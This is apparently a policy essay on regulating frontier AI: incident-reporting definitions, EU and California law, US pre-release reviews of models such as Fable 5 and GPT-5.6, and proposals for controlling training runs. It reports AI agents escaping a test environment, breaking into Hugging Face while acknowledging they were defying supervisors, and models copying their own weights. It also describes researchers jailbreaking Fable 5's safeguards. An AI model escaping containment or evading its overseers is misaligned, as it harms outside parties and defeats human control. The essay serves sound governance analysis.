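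The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the code of practice has similar wording. The guidelines include the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that a breach can count when the model is the attacker. This is a sensible reading, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and the code, which OpenAI had signed, is voluntary.

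The AI Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and the internal model wasn't on sale anywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the law, and a useful report then had to cover both models. If only the internal model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting it.

OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach. The EU's much larger fines and its power to seek a model's withdrawal are of little use if the AI Office never hears about an incident.

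The AI Act allows European regulators to share information they receive with their American counterparts, who could therefore learn from the EU about an accident at a company in San Francisco.

### Proposals to change the definition

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one expert's view that these changes might protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals would find the safeguards harder to afford. That concern is a reason to examine the details closely, but the gap in the law exists whatever OpenAI's motives are.

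OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover a model that escaped but did nothing to outsiders before engineers caught it, or a foreign government's theft of a model's weights. An early report could be especially valuable in these cases, because there might still be time to prevent the harm.

Before writing SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener wrote a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Pho, Wiener said after the July incident that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the vetoed bill's idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models. If the state could order a developer to use such a switch, California would have the power to withdraw a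 model as well as to require reports.

The order also requires officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incident that covers events like the Hugging Face break-in, though the legislature would still have to change the statute. Within days, the governor announced experts to carry out the order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

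Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are still up to date. Nobody has a similar duty to review the definition of an incident, although that definition was the first to fail.

LawAI has published the most detailed proposals, which would require frontier developers to report four kinds of event even if they caused no harm: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and damage to critical infrastructure. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so a company could no longer avoid reporting on the basis of a model's compute. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, since they could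 otherwise avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

The advantage of this list is that people can observe the events on it. An engineer can establish that a model reached the internet when it shouldn't have, without estimating how much more likely a catastrophe has become. The drawback would be more reports about trivial events. A model might get around a minor control several times in a day of testing, and the proposal covers such events even when no harm follows. OES would need a way to accept these cases in bulk, or it could overlook the serious ones.

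LawAI would also leave some room for judgement by having developers report near misses and anything else they considered important for public safety, public health or national security. OES could add categories by regulation, without new legislation. It could also compel records and testimony, have outside experts examine the systems involved, and send confidential warnings to other developers with the same weakness. At present it has no clear authority to send such warnings, even though Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own within days of OpenAI's.

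Quarterly risk reports would replace the current summaries on internal use. Each report would have to address every type of catastrophic risk, so a developer could no longer leave one out by not assessing it. If a risk rose substantially above its last reported level, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the state.

### Federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state law. The draft's rules for frontier models closely follow the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI explains in a commentary that developers would report incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would receive $100 million a year and oversee independent auditors.

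Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill doesn't tie its ban on state rules to the federal duties meant to replace them. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban could survive, leaving no state or federal transparency rules in force.

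A single national report would be simpler for developers than several state reports, and California's SB 53 already lets OES accept compliance with federal reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own. The greater risk is that Congress will copy the states' current definitions and stop the states from improving them. An incident like the one in July could then not be reported to any American regulator.

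## Government review of AI models before release

In June 2026 the US government forced one AI developer to withdraw two new models and persuaded another to withhold a model from the public. Earlier federal testing had been less intrusive. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share their models with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews before release in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order*. That summer the reviews came close to prior approval, although the White House denies approving anything.

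### Executive Order 14409

Officials grew worried after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a way of reviewing such models before release.

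Developers take part in the review voluntarily. It starts with a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners.

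Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before even a limited release, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order gives officials no power to object and does not cover what happens if they find a danger or run out of time. On paper this is a weak form of prior notice, because giving notice is voluntary for developers.

Developers can look up a compute threshold before training starts, but not a secret benchmark. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government published the technical thresholds in its encryption export rules while keeping its assessment methods classified, and she suggests doing the same for AI. The order takes a small step towards this by letting developers ask whether a model still under development is covered.

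An earlier draft of the executive order mentioned 90 days. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says the draft made testing mandatory, whereas techyes, citing the New York Times, says companies would have voluntarily shared models 14 to 90 days before release. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the White House pulled that version when technology executives had already gathered for the signing ceremony. The length of a review matters because, in the break-even calculation, a 30-day review is worthwhile if a dangerous model would otherwise do more than about $23 billion of harm, and a 90-day review only if it would do more than about $66 billion.

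The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore can't use that section as their authority for such a requirement, but the clause doesn't ban licensing. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies have under existing law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

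### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

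On the afternoon of 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

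The government had in effect used a withdrawal power without warning. Anthropic then needed the government's agreement to bring the models back, which amounted to prior approval. The government let Mythos 5 return to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The order contained no details of the danger, and by Anthropic's account officials had provided only verbal evidence. Their concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

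Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't share. But if the company's results are right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have done the same things with models that stayed on the market.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It thinks no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument for a higher threshold, but not against having a withdrawal power. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments under a clear statute.

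The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and companies that defend computer networks lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. De Mooy adds that hospitals, banks and universities discovered that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning. The disruption could easily have been worse, since Fable 5 was only three days old when access ended and few customers could have come to depend on it.

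To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and the older model Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the withdrawal closed one small gap and made the model somewhat less useful.

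The changes in how Anthropic works with the government may matter more. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the argument in June, though officials would still have needed to trust the tests behind the score.

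### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to release the model first to a small group of customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

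About 20 companies, all approved by the government, received access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but it hadn't expected officials to vet each customer. Techopedia reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without prior approval. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The model was released to the public on 9 July.

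OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal order. But the government had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, so the process was prior approval in practice.

A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. They don't seem to have found a hole in its safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of combining the model with other tools.

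The government had a better reason to intervene here than in Anthropic's case. Nobody knew how much the new abilities would help attackers, a short delay could help people find out, and holding back a model is less disruptive than withdrawing it. The full release came 13 days after the limited one. At the illustrative $50 million a week, the delay would have cost about $93 million, or somewhat less because some customers already had access. OpenAI complained that the arrangement kept its best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

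It is harder to tell whether the delay made the model safer. OpenAI had already built the main safeguards and used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. It planned to use the preview partly to learn where its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have named a safeguard that changed because of CAISI's tests.

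The review also missed that OpenAI was losing control of Sol in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. This was happening while officials were deciding which outsiders could safely use Sol.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework at the start of August and briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. The public still hadn't seen the document in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings.

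In *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), Axios's sources say that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the government review the models, and they want versions as close to launch as possible.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses the model, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework restricts internal use while the government decides, but only once the model is nearly ready to launch, when employees may already have been using it for months.

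Open-weights models are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that these models have so far been less capable than the best American ones. That is a reasonable justification for now, since a weaker model adds less to what attackers can already do. But exempting an open model at the frontier would be a mistake, because the government couldn't withdraw it as it did Fable 5.

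Officials told companies at the August briefing that they were thinking about including open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. But many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

OpenAI submitted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to the government's voluntary review before releasing it in September. Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI had itself delayed the release for more safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group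 of trusted testers.

Altman called the review a "productive process", according to AInauten's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have released Astra if officials had objected or had not replied, so the review might have been prior notice, a waiting period or prior approval. They also can't tell which of Astra's restrictions came from the government's tests and which OpenAI would have imposed anyway.

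### Licensing in all but name

Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that OpenAI had received a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

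The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also described a "de facto licensing regime" in comments that Nolan reports. But they want different remedies. Thierer objects that the system is arbitrary and burdensome, while the centre wants Congress to write a proper set of rules.

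By July the government was also choosing which organisations got early access to new models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In August, De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and noted that nobody had published the criteria for approval.

The White House is right that no law requires a developer to get permission, but developers care about what will happen if they go ahead without it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and lost it three days later. Any company that saw this had a strong reason to wait for approval, so the critics have the better argument for June and July. Their argument is weaker for Astra, because OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful.

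The legal basis for this framework is weak. An executive order can't impose new duties on companies unless it relies on powers that Congress has already granted, and De Mooy finds no statute that lets the government demand models for review. She mentions that the government might be able to compel companies through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

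Export controls rest on a statute, so the withdrawal of Fable 5 had some legal basis. But Congress designed them to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, and they are poorly suited to deciding whether a product is safe to sell to Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls their use here an escalation. Anthropic complied with the order, so no court had to decide whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export.

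A company also has fewer rights under this arrangement than under ordinary licensing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for controls on commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's protections for licence holders and from the usual form of court review. A developer could not sue to enforce the licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

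De Mooy would set a maximum length for reviews and let the developer release the model when time runs out. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. This would replace an undefined process with a waiting period. De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, which would reveal little about the tests. Secrecy makes political favouritism harder to detect and helps the companies that have seen the rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the rules.

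### Registration in China

China has reviewed generative AI services offered to its public since August 2023, under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt.

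China's registration requirement for generative AI services works as prior approval in practice, because companies register before launch and wait for the regulator's answer. As written, the 2022 algorithm rules on which the requirement relies call only for after-the-fact notification, since they let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts.

A company first tests its model and sends the results, with information about its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials run their own tests before the national office decides. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model can usually follow a simpler local procedure.

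The national office had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The process commonly takes months. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until 31 August, although for much of that time the rules had not yet been issued.

A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for, including discrimination, violations of privacy and political content that the government forbids. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025.

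These tests mainly concern the content of a model's answers, whereas the American reviews concern what the model could help an attacker do, so China's experience is poor evidence on whether a review can detect dangerous abilities. It does show that an agency can approve hundreds of services if the tests are standard and companies do much of the work. China's limit on wrongful refusals is worth copying, whatever one thinks of the censorship. The United States had published no such limit when Anthropic made Fable 5 block more harmless requests to satisfy the government.

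China's registration rule applies to services, so a company that publishes a model's weights without running a public service may not need to register.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary reviews or require tests before release. Several bills point towards compulsory testing, but they differ on whether a bad result would block a model's release.

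In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and bar them from deploying a model unless they did. Because only participation is required, a developer could comply even if its model did badly. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, or $7 million a week, which is more than the $5 million a week assumed as the developer's gain from early release in the comparison with merger fines.

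The Great American AI Act draft would provide for security testing, and De Mooy reports that it uses the same compute threshold. But the Congressional Research Service doesn't cite the draft as an example of a bill that would require an evaluation before deployment. It cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a model that was very good at breaking into computers could pass that kind of evaluation.

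Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress describes that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the problem. It thinks the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but that the government should have to disclose its use, developers should be able to challenge it in court, and Congress should perhaps be able to overrule it. The government could still act quickly, as it could in June, but with the safeguards that were missing then.

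The two companies at the centre of the summer's events have proposed different laws. OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model if its evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. OpenAI would have private assessors do some of the work. The institute notes that an industry of private assessors would have to start from nothing, and that with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the work faster itself.

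Anthropic published its plan eight days after OpenAI's. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that Anthropic's plan proposes tests modelled on aircraft certification and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model that had failed every test. Officials would then have to let it stay on the market or look for authority to act under another law, as they did with Fable 5.

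## Whether training runs need a different rule from releases

The plans from OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with finished models. Other people want the government to step in before a company starts training one. Their case has four premises:

1. Some serious harms, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it, can happen before any release.
2. A company will be reluctant to give up a model once it has one.
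3. A large training run needs so much hardware that the government can see it coming.
4. Officials can tell from the plans which runs are too dangerous to start.

The weakest point in the case for prior approval is whether officials can judge a training plan. If they cannot, they could still require good security before training, but they would have little basis for deciding which runs to forbid.

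### Harm before release

OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mostly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so a review before release would not have covered it. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents involved had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

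The two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now have much stronger models than the public can use. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, which are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

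The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic has since confirmed that it has such models. A chart it published in December shows three unreleased ones, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. A rule covering only public releases would not require the company to show the government any of the three.

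OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but that answer doesn't address the risks of using a model internally. Anthropic was more direct, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. This is a good argument for checking a company's protection against theft before a training run.

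A strict rule on release could make matters worse. A developer that couldn't sell a model could still use it for research. The developer would then keep some of the benefit, while outsiders would learn less about the model.

Loss of control is a weaker reason to review plans, because it requires a model that already has some capabilities. It can still happen before training ends. In reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this practice and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A check between pretraining and reinforcement learning could therefore come early enough to prevent many such accidents, and would give reviewers a model to examine.

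### Giving up a finished model

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $1.5 billion. Forbidding the run costs the company $500 million in lost profit, while forbidding the release after the $1 billion has been spent costs it $1.5 billion in lost earnings. The company therefore has three times as much reason to fight a decision made after training. Officials would also face pressure from people who had heard what the model could do.

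Companies can evidently keep a finished model from the public, at least for a few months, but they seem to find it harder to stop using it themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and few companies would willingly delete a research tool that good. Some employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

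A company can't take back published weights, but it can delete a newly trained model or lock it away if it has kept every copy secure. Researchers can also study the model under tight restrictions and perhaps learn how to control the next one. Forbidding the run gives up that knowledge. The argument for waiting before an irreversible act therefore applies to training mainly when security is poor.

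### Seeing a run from its hardware

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips, which are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ would need about 2,900, and far more organisations have that many. Even when officials can see a cluster, they can't tell from outside whether it is training a model or running one for customers.

Frontier runs may also be smaller than regulators assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it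 bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips. A reply notes that McCandlish said "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

The reply matters because a rule can work if it covers the most dangerous models, even if it doesn't cover most models. But if algorithms keep improving, the most dangerous models will need fewer chips too. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which it expects to cover more of its own models. That threshold would be reasonable for requiring a short notice but low for requiring months of review.

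Congress could also restrict hardware. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Inspectors can find a building site much more easily than a training run. But companies could keep training in the data centers they already have, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same hardware.

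### Forecasting a model from its plan

Before training, a reviewer has only the design, the security arrangements and the developer's forecasts. The best-established forecasts concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in the essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can help researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

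People can't tell from a model's loss what it will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in log-perplexity, a form of loss. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. But he doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If the developer's chief scientist can't list the new abilities, an official reading the training plan probably can't either.

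Outsiders would also have struggled to predict the loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trends to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who relied on the old trend in February would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 by November, while the new trend implies nearly 0.12. OpenAI admits that its test data is limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI presumably had better forecasts, but an agency that used them would depend on the company it was supposed to check.

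Reinforcement learning makes prediction even harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, according to 凤凰网科技. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A reviewer who ranked these two models by expected loss would have worried more about GPT-4.5, even though it was less capable.

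In the break-even calculation, a four-week review that caught 10 percent of dangerous models was worthwhile only if such a model would otherwise do more than about $110 billion of harm. A review of plans might also catch no more than 10 percent, but officials could do it while the company was still installing chips. If the review caused no delay, wrongful refusals would be the only burden, and the break-even point would fall to about $10 billion. So a quick review alongside the company's preparations is much easier to justify than making the company wait. It should concentrate on security, which officials can inspect before the model exists.

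### Past rules for training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department about planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and computing power.

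In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into a quarterly report on activities planned for the next six months. The department could then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal required prior notice at most, since companies would not have had to wait for permission. If a company planned and started a run between two reports, the government might not have heard about it until training was well under way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule.

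California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, put more emphasis on what developers did before training. It would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol, but not the state's approval.

These duties suited the training stage because a company can build a shutdown system without knowing exactly what the model will do. Governor Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. McCandlish's disclosure strengthens that objection, although SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold starting in 2027.

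The EU's threshold notice, which can be due before training, and California's summaries of internal risk already cover parts of what a separate rule for training runs would cover, but neither requires developers to get approval for a run.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’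 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also covers models that stay inside a company. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. One trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the ban would apparently cover models already in use.

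That may be what some supporters want, but the bill would be hard to apply to a training plan. A company often can't know whether a model has one of these traits until after training and testing, when it would already possess an illegal system. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a company could break the law without intending to build anything forbidden. A licence to train and study such a model under strict security would avoid this problem, though it would permit work that the sponsors want to stop.

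Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. According to Reason, the September bill mentions this term once and never defines it. A narrower law would need a definition, because AI already helps build its successors. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

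### Checks during and after training

Besides reviewing a plan or the finished product, a government could review a model partway through training. Developers save checkpoints during a run, and an agency could require tests on them before training continued. Pachocki has proposed a similar industry agreement, in which developers would commit not to pass a common limit, measured partly by loss, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

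Tying checks to a model's loss has an important advantage over approving plans, because nobody has to predict what a particular model will do. The decision depends on whether safety methods have improved enough. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. But the checks would have to come often. A developer would take about 11 months to lower loss from 0.70 to 0.68 at OpenAI's pace before 2026, and less than seven weeks at the recent pace.

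Kaplan welcomes the proposal but objects to relying on loss alone. Developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry greater risks of misbehaviour. Loss figures also depend on how each company divides text into pieces. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss look lower. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of that difference.

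Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that limiting pretraining perplexity would do more good than harm, despite their concerns. They worry most that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke it. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which a limit on pretraining wouldn't stop.

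Officials could next check the model when the developer wants to use it internally. Prior approval makes more sense at this point than before training, because officials have a real model to test. No outsider has a copy yet, unless someone has stolen it. The law could require approval before anyone let the model work outside a test environment, for example by giving it access to the company's code or the internet. This would be a clearer trigger than "extensive" internal use. The test environment would have to be secure, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from one.

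A single approval wouldn't be enough, because developers keep improving models after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training. An agency could require a new review whenever a model's general capability had risen by a set amount since the last one. If that amount were five points on Anthropic's scale, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 would have required three reviews. A developer couldn't avoid review by making many small changes, because the agency would compare the model with the last version it had reviewed.

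## What each system teaches the regulator

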